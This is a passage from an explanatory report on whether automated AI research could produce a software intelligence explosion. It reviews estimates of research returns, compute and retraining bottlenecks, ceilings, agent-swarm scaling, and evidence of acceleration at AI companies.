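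The weakest step is measuring research effort, which for computer vision meant counting the researchers in the field. If newcomers were on average less productive than existing researchers, useful effort grew more slowly than the headcount and the true r is higher. If much of the progress came from faster computers, which let researchers run more experiments, the real inputs grew faster than the headcount and r is lower. The vision estimate is also based on the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers that a data centre can run depends on the computing power needed to run each one.

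Later estimates don't narrow the range much. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites Ho and Whitfill (2025), who estimate r at 1.89 for language models, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21, and at 1.26 for computer vision. He also uses the published standard error of the chess estimate to calculate a range of about 0.5 to 1.1. So chess programs, which Felten used to argue against an intelligence explosion, are the only case here where r is probably below 1. Even an r of 0.8 is about twice what linear growth would require with λ at 0.6.

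All of these estimates assume that the power law will continue to hold. Eth and Davidson defend this assumption with evidence from other technologies, such as the steady fall in the cost of solar panels as manufacturers have produced more of them. They also admit that if the assumption is wrong, their whole analysis could be too. r must eventually fall, because software on a fixed set of computers can't improve forever. They infer that an explosion is more likely if AI takes over the research soon, while r is still high.

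### From historical estimates to a software-only loop

The historical estimates come from a period when people improved algorithms while their computers also got better every year. A software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software on a fixed stock of computers, would differ in several ways, so Eth and Davidson use their judgement to adjust the estimates.

Eth and Davidson first raise their estimates of r. Training algorithms are only one source of improvement. Developers also get more out of a trained model through fine-tuning, better prompts and scaffolding (extra software that lets a model use tools or tackle a task in stages), and these gains multiply those from better training algorithms. Eth and Davidson think this could as much as double r. New abilities, which efficiency figures mostly leave out, could double it again. With these additions, their best guess for r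 is about 1 to 4.

Eth and Davidson then cut the range for r to about 0.5 to 2 because computing power would no longer grow. This is the weakest step in their estimate, and it extends the range below the threshold. Nobody knows how much past progress in algorithms depended on growing computing power, and they call for research on that question. They expect r to be near the bottom of the range if progress needs large experiments, and near the top if much of it can come from work that needs less computing power, such as prompting and scaffolding.

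Davidson and Houlden make the adjustments one at a time, starting from the computer-vision estimate.

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point: efficiency of training vision systems | none | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after training as well | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | × 3/4 | 3 |
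| Researchers get no new, larger computers with easy discoveries of their own | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Easy gains run out before AI takes over the research | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 comes from two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months, but it measured only the computing needed to reach one fixed level of performance, which excludes discoveries that work only on larger computers. The final subtraction assumes that r falls steadily towards zero as software approaches its limits, and that software will improve about a thousandfold by 2030.

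The adjustments are large compared with the distance between 1.2 and the threshold. The doubling for more capable AI, for example, is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested about 2.5. With the rest of the table unchanged, 1.7 gives an r of about 0.96 and 2.5 gives about 1.64 (both calculated here). So r can be just below 1 or comfortably above it, depending on which reasonable value is used for this one factor. This factor is also the most speculative in the table, because it requires treating a more capable AI as equivalent to some number of extra copies of a less capable one.

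Davidson and Houlden check their result by counting only savings in the cost of running AI, which avoids this conversion, and get an r of roughly 1 to 2. Their main estimate ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. This gives r about a 58% chance of being above 1.

### How fast the simulated explosions are

The returns ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how sharply. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings take about 15 times as long as the first. Halving both λ and β leaves r at 1.2, but each doubling then takes 0.97 times as long as the last, and the total time rises to about 29 times that of the first doubling.

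Davidson and Houlden use the weaker acceleration as their central case. They set λ at 0.6 to account for duplicated work, then halve its effect because they attribute half of software progress to research labour and half to computing for experiments, which stays fixed. Linear growth would then require r to be as low as about 0.23, so even the bottom of their range, 0.4, gives faster than linear growth until software nears its limits.

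Davidson and Houlden's simulations begin when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. That is 900 times as much research labour, but they expect a much smaller speed-up. In their simple economic model, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, because many of them duplicate one another's work. Making every researcher think 30 times as fast avoids that problem and makes progress 5.5 times as fast. Together, the two changes make it 15 times as fast. After looking at surveys of AI researchers and other forecasts, they chose a more cautious median of 8 times, with a range from 2 to 32.

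They then ran the model many times with different values for the initial speed-up, r, the strength of the acceleration and the distance to the limits of software. The table shows the share of simulations in which AI made a given amount of progress, measured in years of progress at the recent pace.

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
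| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

The 60% in the top row is close to the 58% chance that r is above 1, but the two figures measure different things. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed at that speed, one year would bring eight years of software progress. Davidson and Houlden count this as four years of overall AI progress, because they attribute half of recent progress to software and half to improvements in computing. Someone who thinks r is exactly 1, or a little below, can therefore still expect more than three years of overall progress in one year. Ten years of progress in one year would require an unusually large initial speed-up or lasting acceleration.

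In a variant where AI takes over the research gradually, the chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rises to about 30%. Davidson and Houlden attribute the increase to the higher returns and more distant limits they assumed in that variant. They don't put much faith in the specific numbers, and they consider the distance to the limits of software especially uncertain. By their account, Erdil and Barnett (2025) doubt that a software-only explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, whereas Davidson and Houlden expect several further tenfold improvements. Their forecast is still slower than that of Bostrom, who found a transition of days or weeks plausible.

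### Whether more copies can replace better researchers

Measuring AI progress as growth in labour implies that enough mediocre researchers can do the work of any brilliant one, if research depends only on the total amount of labour. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. On the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

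He therefore splits AI progress into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing produces on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the research is held up by the tasks that people still have to do. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same computing is spread across them, so the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow. Each part has its own returns ratio, and whether progress accelerates depends on the smaller of the two.

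For efficiency, Tadepalli gets a ratio of 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. He divides his estimate of efficiency growth, 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold), by the growth of staff at leading AI companies, 0.86 a year (about 2.4-fold). His main source for efficiency is the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. This price reflects the cost of running AI, which is closer to what matters than the cost of training it. But the price data cover only a few models over a short period, and he had to combine them with three estimates based on training.

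He estimates 3.45 for capability, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. He uses METR's time horizon to estimate how quickly AI is taking over research tasks. From the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's collection, he calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The weak point is the assumption that AI research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's collection, and that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer.

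In simulations that vary all of these inputs, both ratios are above 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, since its ratio is the lower one in 80% of the simulations. Published estimates also disagree most about the rate of efficiency progress, by a factor of about ten. An explosion occurs in none of his simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth rates, and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

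## Limits on the speed of self-improvement: computing, time and ceilings

When the returns ratio r is above 1, progress accelerates in equations where AI labour is the only input that grows and every improvement takes effect immediately. Real AI research also needs computers for experiments, months to train new models, and a way to divide the work among many agents. Any of these could slow progress that would otherwise accelerate.

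### Computing for experiments

Suppose AI gives a company a thousand times as many researchers but no more computers for running experiments. The gain depends on how well thought can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding more of one helps little when the other is scarce, just as a hundredth baker adds very little to a bakery with one oven.

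Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula in which research effort F comes from research computing K and labour L:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of computing. The table, calculated for this report, uses γ = 1/2. It starts with one unit of each input and then adds only researchers.

| Researchers | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 0.5 |
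| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 32 | 17 | 2.0 |
| no limit | no limit | no limit | 512 | 2 |

When σ is 0.5, research effort can never more than double. When σ is 0.9, the inputs are still complements, but the cap is 512 times the starting effort. So if computing and labour are complements, research effort has a cap, but that cap may be low or very high.

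Any cap, however, rules out an explosion that continues forever. In Whitfill and Wu's model, r > 1 is enough for such an explosion if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight, and the condition becomes (1−γ)λ > β. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, since even a fixed human staff could then produce an explosion.

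The estimate of σ is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies shifted their spending heavily towards it, as companies do when one input can replace the other. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments close in size to the largest models, instead of raw computing. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't use staff as a replacement. This time Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

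The data can't show which model is right, because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing. They took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong as a result. The estimate of 2.58 is also doubtful, because controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed it if the simpler model were correct. Computing per employee also rose over the period, whereas in a software-only explosion it would fall steeply.

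Much of the disagreement is about how large an experiment must be to be useful. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments on that scale. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before a run and stop it as soon as the result was clear. If each doubling of efficiency doubled both the number of AI workers and the number of useful experiments, research effort in Whitfill and Wu's formula would double whatever the value of σ, and computing would no longer be a bottleneck.

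If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, efficiency gains don't help in this way. Researchers can try to extrapolate from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. But a fixed shortcut like this raises the number of experiments only once. To keep the loop accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

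### Tasks that only people can do

Research tasks that AI can't yet do are another bottleneck, which is why Tadepalli requires fast enough gains in both efficiency and capability. In symbols, his conditions for an explosion are

λη > β (efficiency) and λμ > (1−σ)β (capability)

When the level of technology A rises by 1%, AI does η% more research per unit of computing, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The parameter σ measures how well one research task can replace another.

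Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and does them infinitely fast. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ, the company can do at most about 370 times as much research as its human staff could alone. If tasks can't replace one another at all (σ = 0), the maximum is ten times as much.

This model includes the computing that runs AI workers but not the computing needed for experiments. Both conditions could therefore hold while a shortage of experiments still prevented an explosion. On the other hand, AI never takes over every task in the model, and better-than-human judgement about what to research counts only as extra efficiency. Tadepalli says fully automated research would need a different model.

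### The time each round takes

An AI system has to finish an improvement before it can benefit from it. Ord calls the time for one round of self-improvement the generation time, and shows that singular growth is impossible unless this time shrinks towards zero.

If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date, however fast the gains grow. The hyperbolic technology in the opening section (p = 2) had an asymptote at year 10. If it instead improves in yearly rounds, each adding 0.1A², A is only about 6 in year 10, but reaches about 16,000 in year 15 and 26 million in year 16. The minimum time keeps A finite but delays the explosive growth by only a few years.

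Growth can be faster than exponential and still be finite at every date. Ord gives the example of an AI whose monthly growth rate rises from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, which would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. The usual equation, dA/dt = kA^p, leaves out such cases because all its faster-than-exponential solutions reach infinity in a finite time.

For singular growth, the rounds of self-improvement have to shrink fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the thousandth takes less than nine hours, but the total time grows without limit. If the nth round takes 1/2^n years, the total never exceeds one year.

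| Rounds completed | Total time if T_n = 1/n | Total time if T_n = 1/2^n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.9 years | 0.999 years |
| 1,000 | 7.5 years | just under 1 year |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 years | just under 1 year |

By Ord's theorem, growth is singular exactly when the round times have a finite sum and A rises without limit. If the round times shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite, growth is not singular, however large the gain in each round.

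This classification of growth can be a poor guide to speed, so ruling out a singularity does little to rule out a fast take-off. In one of Ord's examples, T_n is 1/n and each round multiplies A by 2^A. The growth isn't singular, but if A starts at 1, it has more than 600 digits after four rounds, or about two years. In another, T_n is 1/n^1.01 and round n adds only 1/n to A. That growth is singular, but its asymptote is about a hundred years away, and the first million rounds, which take 13 years, add only about 14 to A. (We calculated the sizes and dates for this report.)

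Solomonoff's thought experiment, in which computer speed doubles after 2 years, then 1 year, then half a year, satisfies the theorem. In practice, each doubling has required more labour and money than the last, and manufacturers need time to produce a new generation of chips. On Solomonoff's schedule, they would have about 34 hours for the tenth doubling. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the times needn't halve. It is enough for the nth generation of machines to be n² times as fast as the first, but the time per generation still has to approach zero.

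Ord thinks this is very unlikely. An AI might redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but a better method of pretraining (the long first phase of training) takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of gains quickly if the rest stays the same.

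He finds it plausible that growth would be super-exponential while AI was shortening the rounds, then exponential at a much faster rate than before once the rounds could get no shorter. If each round adds 10% to A, then A grows by 10% a year with yearly rounds and about 140-fold a year with weekly rounds.

### Retraining and data

Training is an obstacle to short rounds because the largest pretraining runs can take several months. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. In their example, training runs last two months and algorithms become 30 times as efficient. Developers could make the next run a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model.

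Repeating this would cut the runs to 20 days, then to about a week, and all the runs together would take three months. But two repetitions require a 900-fold gain in efficiency, and five require a gain of 24 million-fold. The method therefore works only while software is far from its limits. Ord also expects training times to reach a minimum eventually, which would end any singular growth.

Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note for Forethought, tentatively concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it. In his spreadsheet model, retraining made an explosion take about three times as long if the initial training run lasted 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasted 30 days. Unless he chose very extreme values, the explosion took more than ten months in the 100-day case and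 more than seven months in the 30-day case. His simpler theoretical estimate gave a shorter delay because it assumed that training runs would already be very short.

These results make an explosion lasting days or weeks look unlikely as long as developers have to train each generation from scratch. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI could remove that need by modifying existing models or finding improvements that require only brief training.

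Good training data may also run short. Developers now pay experts to demonstrate tasks and set AI systems to reproduce software that people wrote. Neither method supplies examples of work beyond human ability, so AI would have to create better data itself. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that a shortage would slow an explosion but not stop it, partly because reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality. The argument is most convincing where a program can check the answers automatically, as in Go. Ord warns that progress may level off where no such check exists.

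### What more agents add

Most models of self-improvement rely on a growing population of AI researchers, so their results depend heavily on how much each extra researcher adds. In an October 2026 essay on agent swarms (large groups of AI agents working in parallel), Naam argues that adding agents mainly helps a swarm get through many problems sooner, and does much less to help it solve harder ones.

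He contrasts this with the assumptions in well-known models. In Eth and Davidson's example, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. In the multi-agent experiments that Naam relies on, the gains on harder problems diminished much faster, and some levelled off.

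In Jones's equation, λ measures this effect. If λ is 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers make progress about 63 times as fast. If λ is 0.1, they make progress only twice as fast, and r is one-sixth as large for the same β. Naam thinks the best evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse. Under logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount, so λ in effect keeps falling towards zero. If each doubling of efficiency also took a fixed percentage more research than the last, adding agents could not sustain the loop on its own. This fits his estimate in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the present loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

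He acknowledges that his evidence is limited. He compares the curves at 100 agents and extrapolates them to a billion, a ten-million-fold increase. The results could change as models improve and people find better ways to coordinate them. Whether a team can solve a harder problem is also a different question from how fast a research field advances. If AI progress consists mostly of many moderate improvements, solving more problems sooner may be enough to speed it up.

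*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research is like the mathematics at which AI now excels, where great persistence yields many easy results. Naam expects self-sustaining improvement to need conceptual breakthroughs, and he doubts that swarms of agents are nearly as useful for those. OpenAI has announced that around 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in an 88-hour run. The announcement is some evidence against Naam's doubt, but the size of the swarm doesn't show how much the extra agents contributed.

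Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects to using any fixed λ. No number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test changes in sequence. But a fixed λ above zero implies that a company with enough researchers can make technology advance as fast as it likes. Trammell therefore assumes a limit on how much research effort people or AI systems can usefully apply at once. Better simulators, faster chips and better ways of coordinating agents can raise that limit.

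If a company can run a million AI researchers but has useful work for only 10,000 at once, the other 990,000 add nothing for now. Trammell distinguishes three cases for technologies that pass the usual test for an explosion.

| How fast the maximum rises | Result |
| --- | --- |
| At least as fast as the supply of research effort | An explosion, as in the usual models |
| Faster than the technology, but slower than the supply of research effort | A slower explosion |
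| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Possibly faster growth, but no lasting acceleration |

In Trammell's model, a historical estimate of r below 1 still rules out an explosion with fixed inputs, but an estimate above 1 no longer guarantees one. He thinks that a shortage of researchers usually held back progress in the past, so the historical record provides little evidence about what happens when they are abundant.

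AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people because copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

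He still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. To measure the constraint, he proposes giving ever larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and the same amount of time to work on it. Researchers could then see when extra agents begin to duplicate work or get in one another's way.

Steps that have to happen in order also limit how short Ord's generation time can become. If 10 days of a 100-day project consist of computations that must run one after another, even a million agents need at least 10 days to finish it. Faster chips can shorten those 10 days.

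### Ceilings and S-curves

Even a loop that overcame all these obstacles would eventually reach a ceiling. Ord describes several possible ones. A perfect reasoner would still need experiments and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. The energy of the solar system, the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network or the available training data could each set a lower ceiling. Progress could also stall earlier because of limitations in the AI that started it. An intelligence explosion might therefore end far short of omniscience.

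Any growth curve with a ceiling bends into an S, as the exponential curve with a small drag did in the opening section. The next table shows hyperbolic growth in technology with a drag added, dA/dt = 0.1A²(1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling.

| Ceiling | Level in year 5 | Level in year 9 | Year it reaches half the ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.97 | 8.2 | 10.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 9.8 | 10.05 |
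| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

In year 5 the three technologies are almost identical, and even in year 9 only good measurements could distinguish the two with the highest ceilings. Little more than a year later, one technology is levelling off towards 100 while another has passed 500,000. Even if we know that growth must follow an S-curve, we don't know how far the steep part will reach, and early growth barely helps us predict it.

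Eth and Davidson argue that humans are presumably just the first beings on Earth able to do science, not the most intelligent beings possible. They also expect that training the first AI capable of automating AI research will take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses before adulthood, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. These are good reasons to doubt that the ceiling lies just above human ability. They are weaker evidence that today's kind of neural network could improve by many orders of magnitude on a fixed stock of computers, because it might reach one of Ord's lower ceilings first.

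## Measurements of whether AI is speeding up its own development

If AI research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it, steady progress depends on fast-growing spending on staff and computers. If AI gets better faster than the research gets harder, progress would keep speeding up even with those inputs held fixed. Nobody can directly observe which is happening while the leading AI companies are still expanding, so researchers have to estimate how much AI adds to research and whether its contribution is growing fast enough to replace the other inputs.

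A chart of AI capability alone can't show whether AI is speeding up its own development. A company that gained 15 ECI points a year while tripling its research inputs would have the same chart as one that gained 15 points a year without increasing them.

### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out the conditions for what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training computing. In their loop, more capable AI adds to research effort, more research effort improves algorithms, and better algorithms make AI more capable. Here the level of technology A is algorithmic efficiency, so doubling A halves the computing needed to train an equally capable model.

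Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The loop sustains itself if the three elasticities have a product greater than 1.

The returns ratio r relates research effort to algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both roughly triple every year, which makes r about 1.

To link algorithms to capability, they use the relation between a model's ECI score and the computing used to train it. Each doubling of training computing adds about 4.5 ECI points, and they assume that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount. Their equations use natural logarithms, where the same rate is 6.5 points per unit.

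They have almost no evidence on the remaining link, from capability to research effort, so they solve for the value it would need:

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

The loop therefore sustains itself if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive. The choice of scale makes no difference, because if ECI points were half as large, the threshold and each point's effect on research would both be halved.

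This 15% also measures rising difficulty. Gaining one ECI point through better algorithms takes about 15% more efficiency, and with r at 1, keeping up the same pace afterwards takes about 15% more research effort. The question is whether the extra point makes AI useful enough to supply that additional effort.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how near AI is to this using the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, nobody had shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point.

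At 9%, each point gained leads to about 0.56 of a further point through better research. That 0.56 leads to another 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points including the original one. The total is 1/(1 − s), where s is the strength of the loop. If staff and computing keep growing at steady rates, the pace of progress also eventually settles at 1/(1 − s) times what it would be without the loop. The table (calculated here from their inputs) shows what different strengths would mean.

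| Rise in research effort per ECI point | Strength of the loop (s) | Eventual pace compared with no loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5% | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 3% | 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 6% | 0.4 | 1.7 times |
| 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 12% | 0.8 | 5 times |
| 15% or more | 1 or more | keeps rising |

So a loop well below the threshold can still double the pace of AI progress, but it can't keep raising the pace without outside help.

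### The weakest number in the estimate

The 15% depends on growth rates that people have measured in several ways. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, but they also list estimates of 3.5-fold and, for all stages of development together, tenfold. The next table, again calculated from their other inputs, shows how much the choice of rate changes the result.

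| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r | Threshold per ECI point | Loop strength if the fourfold gain is real | Loop strength if the gain is twofold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

With tenfold growth in efficiency and a fourfold gain, the loop would already be self-sustaining. But tenfold growth fits the rest of the calculation badly. Training computing has grown four- to fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold gain in efficiency, that should raise ECI by about 17 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch measures. With a tenfold gain instead, ECI should rise by about 25 points. If efficiency does grow tenfold, each gain in efficiency must add less to ECI than Cunningham and colleagues assume. Reducing that assumed effect to match the measured trend raises the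 threshold back to about 12%.

The 9% is much less reliable. It is based on staff estimates of their own speed, and Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The survey comes from Anthropic's system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points run to Opus 4.8, so the two halves of the calculation cover different models. Faster engineers also don't raise research effort in proportion, because research uses computing as well as labour.

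Other evidence mostly gives a lower figure. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, although they thought it made them three times as fast. A July note from METR (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024. If coding took up half of their time before AI, a standard economic formula implies that they are now √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Adjusting for AI's greater help with low-stakes code lowers this to between 2.3 and 2.7. It would be lower still if AI writes wordier code or code that hardly anyone needs. A gain of 2.5 times over 16 points is about 6% per point.

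Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also considers a true fourfold productivity gain very unlikely. The post interprets such a gain to mean that AI is as valuable as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Its best guess is that this would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate this link, without surveys. Companies presumably spend more on whatever helps their research more, so the share of the research budget spent on running AI systems should indicate how much those systems contribute. Each ECI point then raises research effort by that share multiplied by roughly 0.15 to 0.3, a factor taken from older estimates of how far a better model can replace a larger number of AI workers. For the increase to reach 15% per point, a company would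 have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI. At the low end of the range, even spending the whole budget would give slightly less than 15%.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Outsiders don't know the actual share, so this could mean a rise from 0.1% to 10% or a much larger one.

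All these figures are averages over a period when AI went from being of doubtful use to being used constantly. Suppose the first eight points made staff 1.3 times as productive as before AI, and the next eight made them four times as productive as before AI. The average gain would be 9% per point, but it would be 3% per point in the first half and 14% in the second. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has in fact been rising. One sign is a test of research decisions in which Claude models released in 2025 did better than human researchers half of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. An average below the threshold is therefore only weak evidence that the latest models are below it, and even weaker evidence that the next ones will be.

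### Naam's lower estimate and the rising cost of progress

Naam's claim that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself seems far more sceptical than an estimate that each ECI point raises research effort by 9%, against a threshold of 15%. With the same threshold, his figure implies that each point now raises research effort by only 1.5% to 3%. Over 16 points, that would make research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive.

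Much of the gap could therefore come from disagreement about how much to believe Anthropic's staff. Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold gain to show that even a generous figure falls short, so 9% is closer to their upper estimate than to their best guess. Naam's doubts about adding more AI agents also imply a lower r.

Naam puts more weight on what AI can do without help. He cites the roughly 15-minute time horizon of OpenAI's models on internal research tasks, and Anthropic's figures, in which Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development tasks but completes none autonomously. These are good reasons to doubt that AI could soon run a laboratory alone. They are weaker evidence against a strong feedback loop, because an assistant that needs constant supervision can still make its supervisor much faster.

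According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the one before. They also estimate an economic model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Bloom and his co-authors found this pattern in other fields, and it would be surprising if AI research were exempt. But the cost per unit of progress can rise even as AI does more and more of the work. If a company triples its spending in a year and its progress becomes twice as fast, each ECI point costs 1.5 times as much as before, even if AI caused the whole speed-up. Finding out whether AI is offsetting the rising difficulty would require knowing how much the same progress would have cost without it.

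Rising costs also matter less if more capable AI brings in enough revenue to cover them. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company grows faster. Cunningham and colleagues describe this second loop, in which companies earn revenue from more capable AI and spend it on computing, but leave it out of their estimate because they expect it to be slower.

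### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw unreleased models' benchmark scores and data on the computing used for training, headcount and AI use, and they interviewed about fifteen employees.

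Anthropic started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, according to a statement by its co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it free use of their models. The assessment isn't entirely independent of the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, since Cunningham works at METR.

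Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could help other companies go faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, but readers still have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

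METR's main measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, called AECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence it saw, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

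METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration. If training computing kept growing at its old rate, the other sources of progress must have sped up by more than total progress did. With the inputs that Cunningham and colleagues use, better algorithms accounted for about 42% of earlier progress, so algorithms would have had to improve about three times as fast as before to make total progress 1.9 times as fast.

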